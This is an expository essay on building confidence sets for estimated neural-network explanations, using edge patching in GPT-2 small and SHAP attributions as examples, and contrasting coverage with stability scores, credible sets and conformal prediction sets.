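# Confidence sets for explanations of neural networks estimated from finite samples

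## What an explanation estimates, and from which samples

A neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts to fit data. Reading the weights rarely reveals why the network produced a given output, so researchers compute explanations, such as how much an input feature mattered to a prediction, which internal parts produce a behaviour, or what a single neuron responds to. Nearly all of these explanations are estimated from a limited number of inputs. Repeating the analysis on another few hundred inputs would give somewhat different numbers, and sometimes a different explanation. A confidence set is a standard statistical way to express this uncertainty. It is a range or collection of answers, computed from the sample by a method that includes the right answer at a stated rate over repeated samples. To build one for an explanation, researchers must first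 define what the right answer is and what counts as another sample.

### Networks and the explanations people compute

Much of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer updates. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of component that make these updates. Attention heads compute weighted combinations of the representations of earlier tokens, and MLP modules apply a nonlinear transformation at each position. An activation is any number the network computes on the way from input to output, so unlike a weight, it can change with the input. A connection, or edge, is a route by which one component's output reaches a later component.

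Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a neural network. In patching, they run the network on one input but give one component or connection the value it has on a different input. The resulting change in the output is the patching effect.

A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that its discoverers say produces a behaviour. In the survey's example of pronoun resolution, some attention heads might attend to the candidate antecedents, and certain MLP neurons might then raise the probability of the correct one.

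Feature attribution usually scores how much each input feature contributed to an output, without examining the network's internals. The best-known score, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory. It is the change in the output when a feature is added to those already known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

A neuron label is a short description, such as "names of cities", of what activates a neuron or a learned internal feature. Language models now write many of these labels. The usual check is whether a label predicts activity on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a label can pass this check even if the feature plays no causal role in what the network does.

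### The running example: one connection in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, few enough that researchers can patch its connections one at a time. They often study it on a task called Greater-Than. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", and a sensible continuation is a number above 32. The output measure, Y, is the probability the network assigns to continuations above 32 minus the probability it assigns to the rest. Each prompt x has a corrupted partner x′, for instance the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year.

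Now take one connection e, say from a head in a middle layer to an MLP module in a later one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define its score on one pair of prompts as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

where Mₑ(x) is the value the connection carries when the network reads x. The ordinary run on x supplies Y(x, Mₑ(x)). For Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) the network still reads x, but the connection carries what it would have carried on the corrupted prompt. If Y falls from 0.80 to 0.72 (invented figures), the score is −0.08. For a given pair there is nothing to estimate, since two runs of the network yield the score exactly.

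The claim people want to make, however, is about the task and not about one sentence. So Méloux and colleagues posit a distribution D over pairs of prompts and define the target as the mean score over that distribution:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D.

This mean is the example's explanation parameter, or estimand, which is the number the method would return with unlimited data. An estimator is a procedure that computes an estimate of the parameter from a finite sample. The obvious estimator here is the average of the scores over n sampled pairs.

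An estimator's error comes from bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average over many samples and the parameter. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. For exact scores on n independently drawn pairs, the sample average has no bias, and its variance is the variance of a single score divided by n.

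When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small for every connection and input, the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often close to half its mean. For such a connection, averaging over 25 pairs gives a standard error of about 10% of the mean. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 pairs bring it down to about 5%.

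Exact patching takes a lot of compute, because every connection needs its own runs on every pair. A common shortcut, edge attribution patching, replaces the patched run with a first-order approximation, the gradient of the output measure times the difference between the two activations. The approximate scores were noisier relative to their mean, with standard deviations that often exceeded it, and their means were generally lower than those of the exact scores. Using more prompts averages out the noise but doesn't change the bias, because the average converges to the mean of the approximate score, which is not μₑ.

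The score S varies from pair to pair, but its mean μₑ is fixed for a given D. When Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property", the description fits S but not μₑ. More data reduces the error in the estimated mean. The spread of S across prompts is a property of the network, so more data only makes the estimate of that spread more precise. A connection can therefore have a very narrow interval around μₑ and still matter a great deal on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

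Changing D therefore also changes the parameter. Using prompts about prices instead of the dates of wars, or corrupting the prompts differently, defines another μₑ. Taking the median of the scores instead of the mean also changes the parameter if their distribution is skewed. Two analysts who make these choices differently can get different numbers and both be right.

### What another sample would change

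"Another sample" can mean several things. In the example, it most naturally means other prompts from the same distribution, and the division by n describes this variation.

The interventions may be random as well. Instead of writing a corrupted sentence, an analyst can produce x′ by adding random noise to the numbers that encode the prompt's tokens. Each draw of noise gives a new score for the same x, and averaging over draws removes this variation. Raising the amplitude of the noise, however, changes the target of estimation to the connections that carry the effect of a larger disturbance.

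Feature attributions have the same structure, and the randomness of the intervention can be large. Computing a Shapley value requires specifying what the model would output if some features were unknown, and the popular SHAP method fills in those features with values from a sample of background records. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant whom a classifier rejects with high confidence. One run of the explainer ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same classifier and applicant, differing only in the explainer's random draws, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Hwang, Lee and colleagues treat the choice of background distribution, by contrast, as part of the estimand. Replacing the background records with a few cluster centres made the runs agree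 more closely, but could move the result far from the one obtained with the full set.

The network itself is also the product of a random process. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) divides the randomness of training into the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and stochastic regularisation, such as switching off random units during training. It recommends varying each of these separately and comparing the resulting models' attributions as well as their accuracy, because models of equal accuracy can rely on different features. The training data are also a sample from the population they represent.

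Hwang and colleagues compared the two levels by using separate random seeds for training and for explaining. On their smaller data sets, of 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the SHAP explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the larger ones, of about 45,000 records, the explainer was usually the greater source of disagreement. This did not fully separate the two levels, because the seed they varied did not control all of the sampling inside the explainer. In practice, a larger explanation budget helps only with the variation from the explainer.

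Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, put the same separation into a formula. They study partial dependence, the average prediction of a model when one feature takes a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. The truth they aim at is the partial dependence of the real relationship between features and outcome, which they know because they simulate the data. The expected squared error then splits into

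squared bias + model variance + estimation variance.

Estimation variance comes from the records used to compute the average, and it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Model variance comes from training the model and would remain even with infinitely many records. The bias includes the model's own systematic error and possibly an additional error from computing the explanation on the training data. In the simulations, that additional error was negligible, and the larger size of the training set mattered more. Averaging over the models of a cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data, reduced the model variance, especially for models that overfit.

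### The network, or the process behind the data

Whether the error should include model variance depends on the question. Someone who asks why a classifier refused a loan is asking about that particular classifier, so the error doesn't include how the explanation would have differed if the bank had trained another one. A biologist who trains a model on gene measurements wants to learn about the disease rather than the model. If another training run would have singled out other genes, that difference is part of the error.

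The two questions can require different formulas as well as different error bars. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones, while the observational version uses the dependence between them to guess the unknown features. The paper applies both to a linear model trained to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, as it must for any feature the model doesn't use, while the observational version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses.

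Neither the interventional nor the observational version is a mistake. For a credit model, changing the top-ranked features was much better at lowering the predicted risk when the ranking was interventional. In an experiment with real expression data for 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. More data would not make the two versions agree, because they estimate different parameters.

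Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two purposes model audit and scientific inference, and criticise much of the literature for conflating them. The difference is hard to see in a classical statistical model. They fit a line that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their language grades and get a slope of 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the model's assumptions hold, that slope describes the pupils as well as the model. A small neural network that uses all the available attributes predicts better, with a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0 for the line. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils or schools, so anything we learn about them has to come from the behaviour of the network as a whole.

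*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) distinguishes four targets of explanation: the fitted model, the observed data, the population they came from, and the true causal mechanism. Claims about each successive target need stronger support. An explanation may describe a model perfectly but fail to generalise to the population, and a pattern in the population need not be causal.

A confidence interval must account for more uncertainty when an explanation is meant to describe the population rather than one fitted model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explanations of a fixed model, where the only uncertainty comes from averaging over a finite sample, from explanations at the level of the learning procedure, where variation between refitted models also counts. An interval for a fixed model is appropriate for auditing that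 model but too narrow for a claim about the population.

The patching effect in GPT-2 small is an audit quantity, because the weights are public and fixed, and patching is used to study the model itself rather than the wars described in the prompts. Showing that language models in general compare numbers this way would require testing other networks, not just more prompts. It would also require a new definition of the parameter. The heads within a layer could swap places without changing what the network computes, so "head 5 of layer 8" in one training run has no natural counterpart in the next.

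### Explanations as parameters inferred from recorded computations

So far the parameter has been a number or a curve, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to every kind of explanation. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. Explanation methods have produced similar results, including plausible findings in networks with random weights. As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a parameter of a statistical model and inferring it from traces, which are records of the network's activations and outputs, with or without interventions.

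An explanation, on this account, is a simplified stand-in for the network that should answer certain questions as the network itself would. Three choices define the task:

- a distribution μ over queries, such as "what would the output be if this component were switched off?" (this μ is unrelated to the mean effect μₑ above);
- a set 𝓔 of admissible explanations, for example all subgraphs of the network, or all linear classifiers on a layer's activations;
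- an error measure D, which scores the distance between the explanation's answer and the network's. (The letter D stood for the distribution of prompt pairs in the running example.)

The risk of an explanation is its expected error over queries drawn from μ. The right explanation is the one in 𝓔 with the lowest risk, and a method such as circuit discovery estimates it. The researcher samples only finitely many queries and, for many of them, can only approximate the answer from a finite sample of inputs.

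Familiar methods turn out to be special cases:

| Method | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (reading a concept off activations) | What is the label, given these activations? | Linear or other simple classifiers | Classification loss |
| Feature attribution | What does the network output near this input? | Sums of one contribution per feature | Gap between the sum and the output |
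| Circuit discovery | What does the network output when everything outside the circuit is switched off? | Subgraphs of the network | Divergence between output distributions |

The running example also fits this formalism. Each query concerns the patching effect S of e on one pair of prompts, an admissible explanation is a single number c that serves as the answer to every query, and the error is the squared difference. The expected error E[(S − c)²] has its unique minimum at c = μₑ, where it equals the variance of S. With absolute error, the best answer would be the median of S, so the choice of error measure determines which parameter the method estimates.

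*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways in which explanations fail into four modes.

**Estimation error** consists of instability from finite samples, random seeds and analysis settings, and error from omitted corrections, such as the one missing from the salmon study. In the example, it is the distance between the average over 100 pairs and μₑ.

**Misspecification** means that even the best admissible explanation answers the queries badly. The variance that remains at c = μₑ is a mild case, because one number cannot represent the connection's effect on each prompt.

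**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations achieve the same lowest risk, so even unlimited data of the given kind would not distinguish between them. The simplest case is a network with two redundant pathways, each sufficient alone. The paper describes this as the deepest of the four problems. Where it occurs, reporting the result honestly means giving the whole equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit equally well.

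**A mismatch between quantity and claim** arises when researchers measure one thing and report another. They may use a probe to show that a concept can be read off a layer, then write that the network computes the concept there. A similar mistake could occur in the running example. The mean patching effect μₑ is well defined and unique, but no value of it can establish that "this connection is where GPT-2 compares years."

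A confidence set built by resampling prompts accounts only for the part of estimation error that comes from the prompts. The other three modes can all be present even when the interval is narrow and contains the parameter it estimates.

One objection to the framework is that researchers choose the triple, so they could pick queries and candidates that make a favoured explanation win. The paper concedes this. It argues that researchers should report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption, and that once the choice is fixed, the best explanation is a matter of fact. That seems right, but disclosure helps only readers who can tell how much the choice mattered. The paper also excludes exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, studies of what human users understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The last exclusion is a large one because requests to a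 deployed chatbot change from month to month, so an average over last spring's prompts describes only last spring's requests.

### Explanations as descriptive statistics of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, also want the field to learn from statistics, but they propose less technical apparatus. In their view, an explanation summarises a function the way a mean or median summarises a data set too large to take in. They define a statistic of a function as a rule that takes the function f, a probability distribution over inputs and possibly one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP values satisfy this definition, as do a model's error rate on new data and the standard measures of its fairness, though people do not usually call these last two explanations.

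The definition is easy to satisfy, and Bordt and colleagues emphasise a further requirement. A statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises some intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation meets this requirement because it answers the question "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" Most feature attributions fail it. They are all supposed to measure which features are important, but they disagree too much to all be formalising the same concept. Benchmarks cannot settle the matter, they argue, just as a contest on sample data sets could not decide whether the mean is better than the median, because the two answer different questions.

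They briefly extend the argument to work on network internals, where one still has to ask what concept a chosen statistic relates to and what questions one can answer with it. Two networks can compute the same function with different internal parts, so in a footnote they let the rule in their definition act on the network's parameters instead of on the function. With that change, μₑ is a statistic in their sense, because it takes a network and a distribution of prompts and returns one number.

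*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the descriptive view for queries about what a network does when left alone, but objects that many claims concern interventions ("this component implements this step"), which need a causal model. This objection has little force for the running example, because the intervention is itself a computation on the network and its average result is as descriptive as any other average. The real disagreement is over non-identifiability. A descriptive statistic has exactly one value for a given network and distribution, whereas several subgraphs may qualify equally well when someone presents a circuit as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Someone who holds strictly to the descriptive view can decline to make such claims, but many researchers who look for circuits want to make them.

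The difference between the two views matters little for sampling error. The statistic of Bordt and colleagues describes a whole probability distribution, but analysts have only a sample from it. The computed result is therefore an estimate under either view, and it needs a statement of its possible error.

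## What a confidence set promises, and what resembles it

An interval reported beside an estimated explanation may be a confidence interval for an average effect, a measure of how much the effect varies between prompts, or a range where the effect on the next prompt will probably fall. These intervals look the same on the page, so readers need to know which procedure produced them.

### Coverage

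Suppose a researcher samples n pairs of prompts and computes a patching score on each. The scores follow some distribution P. The researcher does not know P but assumes that it belongs to a collection 𝒫, the statistical model, which might contain every distribution on the numbers from −2 to 2. Each P has its own value θ(P) of the explanation parameter, here the mean effect μₑ of one connection in GPT-2 small. A procedure C that turns the n scores into a set of values is a confidence procedure at level 1 − α if

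Pr(C contains θ(P)) ≥ 1 − α, for every P in 𝒫.

For a 95% set, α is 0.05. The set is random because it depends on which prompts the researcher drew, while the parameter is a fixed number. If a thousand research groups each drew their own pairs and computed a 95% interval, we would expect at least 950 of them to contain μₑ. The condition has to hold for every P in the model because nobody knows which one produced the data. *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) calls a procedure exact if its coverage equals 1 − α, and conservative if it is valid but covers more often than that.

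The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1937. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, summarise his procedure as collecting the data, computing two limits, and stating that the parameter lies between them. Someone who always follows this procedure with 95% intervals will make a false statement at most 5% of the time in the long run.

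### Building a set by inverting tests

A hypothesis test at level α checks whether the data are compatible with one candidate value c, and rejects c with probability at most α if c is the true value. *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (Dalmasso, Izbicki and Lee, 2020) describes the classical way to build a confidence set from such tests, which is to test every possible value and keep those that the test does not reject.

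This holds because the set excludes the true parameter value only if the test of that value rejects it, which happens with probability at most α. The procedure may involve infinitely many tests, but it needs no correction for their number because only the test of the true value can make the set exclude it.

If 400 scores have an average of −0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.10 (invented figures), the standard error is 0.10/√400 = 0.005. A standard approximate test at the 5% level rejects a candidate value c if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the average. It rejects 0, which is 16 standard errors away, and keeps −0.075, which is one standard error away. The values it keeps form the usual 95% confidence interval, from about −0.090 to −0.070.

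Conversely, rejecting every value outside a confidence set is a valid test. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers both directions and notes that the values a test keeps need not form an interval. For example, if a measurement determines the size of an effect but not its sign, the set can have two separate pieces, one on each side of zero.

The parameter can also be an item on a list instead of a number. *Model Class Selection* (2025) applies the same inversion to a finite list of candidates, testing each one and keeping those that are not rejected. The list may contain several right answers, and the guarantee then applies to each of them separately. The same construction could work for a list of neuron labels or circuits if someone can devise a valid test for each candidate. However, failing to reject a candidate is only weak support for it, because a test with little data rejects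 almost nothing.

### Guarantees at a given sample size and in the limit

The definition above says nothing about how large n must be. Derumigny and colleagues separate three versions of validity, each of which implies the next:

- **Finite-sample:** coverage is at least 1 − α at every n, for every P in 𝒫.
- **Uniform asymptotic:** the lowest coverage over all P in 𝒫 has a limit of at least 1 − α as n grows.
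- **Pointwise asymptotic:** for each P taken separately, coverage has a limit of at least 1 − α as n grows.

(Where coverage does not settle down to a limit, the condition applies to its limit inferior.)

The gap between the last two can be large. Suppose a connection has a patching effect of −0.5 on a fraction p of prompt pairs and exactly 0 on the rest, so that μₑ = −0.5p. The usual interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For any fixed p above zero, its coverage tends to 95% as n grows, so it is valid pointwise. But with n = 100 and p = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that all the sampled scores are zero. The estimated standard error is then also zero, so the interval is the single point 0 and misses the true value of −0.005. Coverage is therefore at most 63%. A sample of 10,000 has the same problem at p = 0.0001. At every n, the interval fails far more than 5% of the time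 for some connection that matters only on rare prompts.

Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap*, explain why the uniform version is more useful. For any tolerance, there is a sample size beyond which coverage falls short of 1 − α by no more than that tolerance for every P. A procedure that is valid only pointwise has no single sample size that works for every P, so even very large samples can be misleading.

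In the example the scores take only two values, so estimating μₑ amounts to estimating the proportion p. Derumigny and colleagues prove that no confidence set for a proportion can be valid at every n and also have coverage that tends uniformly to exactly 1 − α. A set that is valid at every n must therefore be wider than necessary for some values of p, even in very large samples.

A finite-sample guarantee for means in general is impossible without some restriction on 𝒫. A one-in-a-million outcome can move the mean by any amount if it is extreme enough, but a sample of a few hundred will almost never include it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents Bahadur and Savage's classical theorem that a procedure that covers the mean for every distribution with a finite mean cannot return intervals of finite length.

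A known range removes the obstacle. The finite-sample intervals in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), for example, rely on the data lying between two known limits. The output measure in the Greater-Than task is a difference between two probabilities, so a patching score always lies between −2 and 2. If the researcher instead measured the effect on the network's raw output scores, before they are converted into probabilities, there would usually be no useful bound, and the guarantee would need another assumption. Derumigny and colleagues, for instance, assume a limit on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are.

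These guarantees also require the researcher to fix n in advance. Someone who keeps adding prompts until the interval excludes zero will find effects that do not exist. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore offers confidence sequences alongside ordinary intervals. The coverage of a confidence sequence holds at all sample sizes at once, so a researcher can watch the result and stop at any time. The parameters are patching effects and measures of how faithfully an explanation reproduces the network's behaviour under intervention. Asiaee applied the method to handwritten digits and to circuits in GPT-2 small, certified some claims of high fidelity, and found that some apparent differences between explanation methods lacked statistical support.

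### Coverage without information

A procedure can have exactly 95% coverage for every distribution at every sample size and still be useless. For example, it can ignore the data and return every possible value with probability 0.95 and the empty set with probability 0.05. Morey and colleagues discuss a 50% version that returns the whole number line if the first of two observations is larger than the second, and the empty set otherwise.

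So a good procedure also has to exclude false values, as often as possible. The useless procedure excludes a false value 5% of the time, as often as it excludes the true one, so as a test it rejects at random. Among procedures with the same coverage, researchers therefore prefer the one with the smallest sets on average.

Less extreme versions of this procedure appear in serious statistics. Derumigny and colleagues show that any uniformly asymptotically valid set can be given a finite-sample guarantee at any slightly lower confidence level. The modified set is the full range of possible values until n is large enough for the original set to reach that level. The guarantee is valid, but the set is uninformative at the sample sizes where people most want a guarantee.

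*Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure* (2026) considers experiments that may fail as a whole, with a probability up to a declared limit. If that limit is below α, a stricter ordinary set compensates for these failures. Otherwise, the method returns the full range with a probability chosen before anyone sees the responses. For example, if the ordinary set would miss 10% of the time, returning the full range in half the cases reduces the misses to 5%. The resulting coverage is valid, but half the experiments yield no information.

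A confidence set can also be too large without anyone noticing, because it still passes every check of validity. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) calls sets "extremely conservative" if their probability of missing the parameter tends to zero when it should tend to α.

An empty set can be a valid result. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) examines a parameter that cannot be negative. When the data fall far enough below what would be expected at zero, one procedure returns the empty set, and it has the stated coverage at every value of the parameter. Returning the single value 0 instead raises the coverage at zero above the stated level, though it looks more sensible. An empty set means the tests rejected every value the model allows. This may be one of the permitted 5% of failures, or a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong.

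### What follows after seeing one interval

The researcher with 400 scores now has the interval from −0.090 to −0.070. Before sampling, the procedure had a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains μₑ, the connection's mean effect. Now the interval and μₑ are both fixed, and the interval either contains μₑ or does not. It therefore does not follow that μₑ has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval. Morey and colleagues call that inference the fundamental confidence fallacy, and quote Neyman's answer to whether the probability still applies to a particular sample: "obviously in the negative". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review, reports that the mistake is common even among people with long research experience.

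The useless procedure shows why the distinction matters. Once we see which set it returned, 95% is not a sensible probability that the set contains the true value, because the empty set never contains it and the full range always does.

Morey and colleagues also use a less artificial example. A submarine ten metres long has a hatch at its midpoint, and two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The interval between the bubbles contains the hatch 50% of the time. Suppose the bubbles surface 2.5 metres apart. The point halfway between them is then equally likely to be anywhere within 3.75 metres of the hatch, and the interval contains the hatch only if that point is within 1.25 metres of it, which happens one time in three. If the bubbles are more than five metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch. The narrowest intervals, which look the most precise, are therefore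 the least likely to contain the hatch.

Lee (2026) objects in *Confidence as Forecast* that saying of an interval "it either covers or it doesn't" is no help to someone who has to act. Lee treats the confidence level as a forecast of whether an interval contains the parameter, and proves that 1 − α is the best constant forecast under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A forecaster should revise the forecast if some feature of the interval is informative about coverage. In the submarine example, using the interval's width reduced the forecast's mean squared error from 0.25 to about 0.12. But the revision only works if the relation between the feature and coverage is the same for every value of the parameter, which Lee calls a very strong assumption.

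Lee's reading seems a reasonable way to act on an interval, and for a standard interval around a normal mean it leaves the forecast at 95%. But the forecast still describes how often such intervals contain the true value, so a researcher with other evidence about the connection, such as an earlier run on 10,000 pairs that gave −0.12, should not assign 95% probability to the range from −0.090 to −0.070. Combining the earlier result with the interval requires a model of both data sets or a prior distribution.

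### The spread of effects across inputs

The same 400 scores can also give a much wider interval. If they are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between −0.28 and 0.12. Patching the connection raises the output measure instead of lowering it on about one pair in five. The confidence interval for the mean is only 0.02 wide and contains about 8% of the individual scores, so it would be a very poor guide to the effect on the next prompt.

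With 40,000 pairs, the confidence interval would shrink to about −0.081 to −0.079, while the range of individual scores would stay the same. The difference is easy to miss in a chart, where error bars may show either one standard deviation of the scores or one standard error of the mean. For the original sample, the standard deviation bars would be twenty times as long as the standard error bars.

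### Stability under resampling

Researchers often check an explanation by rerunning the method on bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original data. They then report how often a connection appears in the resulting circuits, or how much the circuits overlap, and this stability score can look like a confidence level.

Suppose a circuit includes every connection whose mean effect exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. One connection has an estimated mean effect of 0.06 in absolute value, with a standard error of 0.01, so it will appear in about 84% of the bootstrap circuits. This does not mean that the connection has an 84% probability of belonging in the circuit, or that any set has 84% coverage. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the size of the effect runs from 0.04 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with values on both sides of the threshold.

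A method can also be stable and wrong. An algorithm that returned the same circuit for any data would be perfectly stable. A more realistic example is edge attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that becomes more stable as the sample grows but remains biased.

The bootstrap can produce confidence sets when it is used to approximate the distribution of a root, which is a function of both the sample and the parameter, such as √n times the difference between the estimate and the parameter. The quantiles of that approximation give limits for the parameter. Romano and Shaikh prove that the resulting set is uniformly valid under certain conditions on 𝒫 and the root. A stability score involves no comparison with the parameter, so no such proof is possible for it.

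### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over the possible values of the parameter and updates it with the data. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the updated probability, so given this prior and these data, the parameter has a 95% probability of lying in the set. A confidence interval does not support that statement. Bayesian versions of LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around one input, report credible sets.

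In exchange, the researcher gives up a guarantee that holds for every value of the parameter. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) warns that credible intervals do not in general contain the true value at their nominal rate over repeated data sets. Suppose a researcher expects most connections to do little, and chooses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the 95% credible interval is centred halfway between the estimate and zero, with a half-width of 0.028. It contains the true value more than 99% of the time for a connection with no effect, but about 11% of the time for one with a true mean effect of −0.08.

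If the effects of all the connections follow the prior, the average coverage across them is 95%. That may be good enough for describing the whole network, but it is a poor guarantee for someone interested in the few strong connections, where the interval fails most often. With more data, the prior usually matters less and the two kinds of interval tend to agree.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a set that contains the next observation, rather than a parameter, with probability at least 1 − α. It requires only that the observations be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

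Prediction sets are also built by inverting tests, which may be why people confuse them with confidence sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes adding a trial value for the next observation to the data and testing whether the enlarged data set still looks exchangeable. The prediction set consists of all the trial values that pass. The hypothesis being tested is about the joint distribution of the data and involves no parameter.

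Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, use the name "confidence sets" for sets of possible labels for an image, which are actually prediction sets. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) emphasises that researchers can check a prediction set on held-out data, because they see the outcomes it was supposed to contain, but cannot check a confidence set for a population mean this way, because they never observe the mean.

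Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) applied this technique to feature attribution in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. They explained a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, so a Shapley value shows how much a feature raises or lowers that uncertainty for one input. They fit the model on half of the data and compute the feature's Shapley value for each record in the other half. The interval runs between two of these values, chosen by rank. With 1,000 values and α = 0.1, it runs from the 51st smallest to the 951st.

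A new record's Shapley value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the others, so it falls inside the interval with probability 900/1,001, slightly below 90%. Starting the interval at the 50th smallest value would raise the probability slightly above 90%. In a simulation with ten features, the intervals reached the nominal 90% coverage for every feature. Watson and colleagues used them to judge whether a feature's contributions concentrate around zero, and at one point called them confidence intervals.

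Such an interval need not contain the population mean. Suppose a connection has a patching effect of 0 on 97% of prompt pairs and −0.5 on the other 3%. With 1,000 scores, the same method will almost always give a 90% interval containing only 0. That interval contains the next score 97% of the time, which is above the nominal 90%. But the mean effect is −0.015, which the interval almost never contains, and more data would make it even less likely to do so.

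The mean Shapley value would not be a useful target in this study because, under the ideal definition, it is exactly zero for every feature, important or not. In the version used in the experiments, each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between conditional expectations, and these differences average to zero over the population. Measuring importance in the population requires a confidence interval for another parameter, such as the mean absolute Shapley value.

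A year later, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, applied the idea to networks that first predict concepts a person can recognise, such as stripes, and then use them to predict a label. They held out 10% of the data and measured how badly the predicted concepts fitted each held-out image. A quantile of these misfit scores determines which concepts go into the set for a new image. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the sets missed true concepts 9.4% of the time on handwritten digits and 9.1% on everyday photographs. Conformal work on explanations has continued, for example in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025).

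The target here is the list of concepts that truly apply to one new image. This list changes from image to image, so it is not a population parameter, such as the share of images on which the network's decision depends on stripes. The guarantee also holds only on average over images. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that coverage can differ considerably between kinds of input, and that people overlook this when they apply the stated level to a single set. For example, the concept sets could miss far more than 10% of the time on blurred photographs if they missed less often on clear ones. Even a set that lists exactly the right concepts describes what is in the picture, not what the network used to classify it.

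## Intervals for a single effect in small samples

Two standard procedures applied to the same hundred patching scores can give 95% intervals whose widths differ by more than a factor of five. Standard procedures make different assumptions about scores that do not appear in the sample, and some have their stated coverage only in the limit of large samples.

Suppose a researcher patches one connection in GPT-2 small on Greater-Than prompts, but measures only the probability of continuations above 32. The score for a pair of prompts is the drop in that probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. The scores of n independently drawn pairs average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. These figures are invented, but Méloux and colleagues also found standard deviations of about half the mean. The parameter is the mean drop over all pairs the researcher could have drawn.

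### The normal approximation and the bootstrap

The usual interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the scores.

With 100 pairs, the half-width is 1.96 × 0.25/10 = 0.049, so the interval runs from 0.451 to 0.549. With 1,000 pairs, the half-width is 0.0155. The coverage guarantee is asymptotic, so the actual coverage in a small sample may differ from 95%.

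Student's t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier, 2.26 for ten scores and 1.98 for 100. Derumigny and colleagues mention it as one of the rare intervals with exactly nominal coverage at every n when the scores are normally distributed. Scores confined between −1 and 1 cannot be exactly normal, so the t interval's guarantee here is also only asymptotic.

The percentile bootstrap does not use the normal formula. The researcher averages the scores in each of about 10,000 bootstrap samples and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages as the interval's limits. In the example, these limits would lie about 0.049 from the observed average, as with the normal formula.

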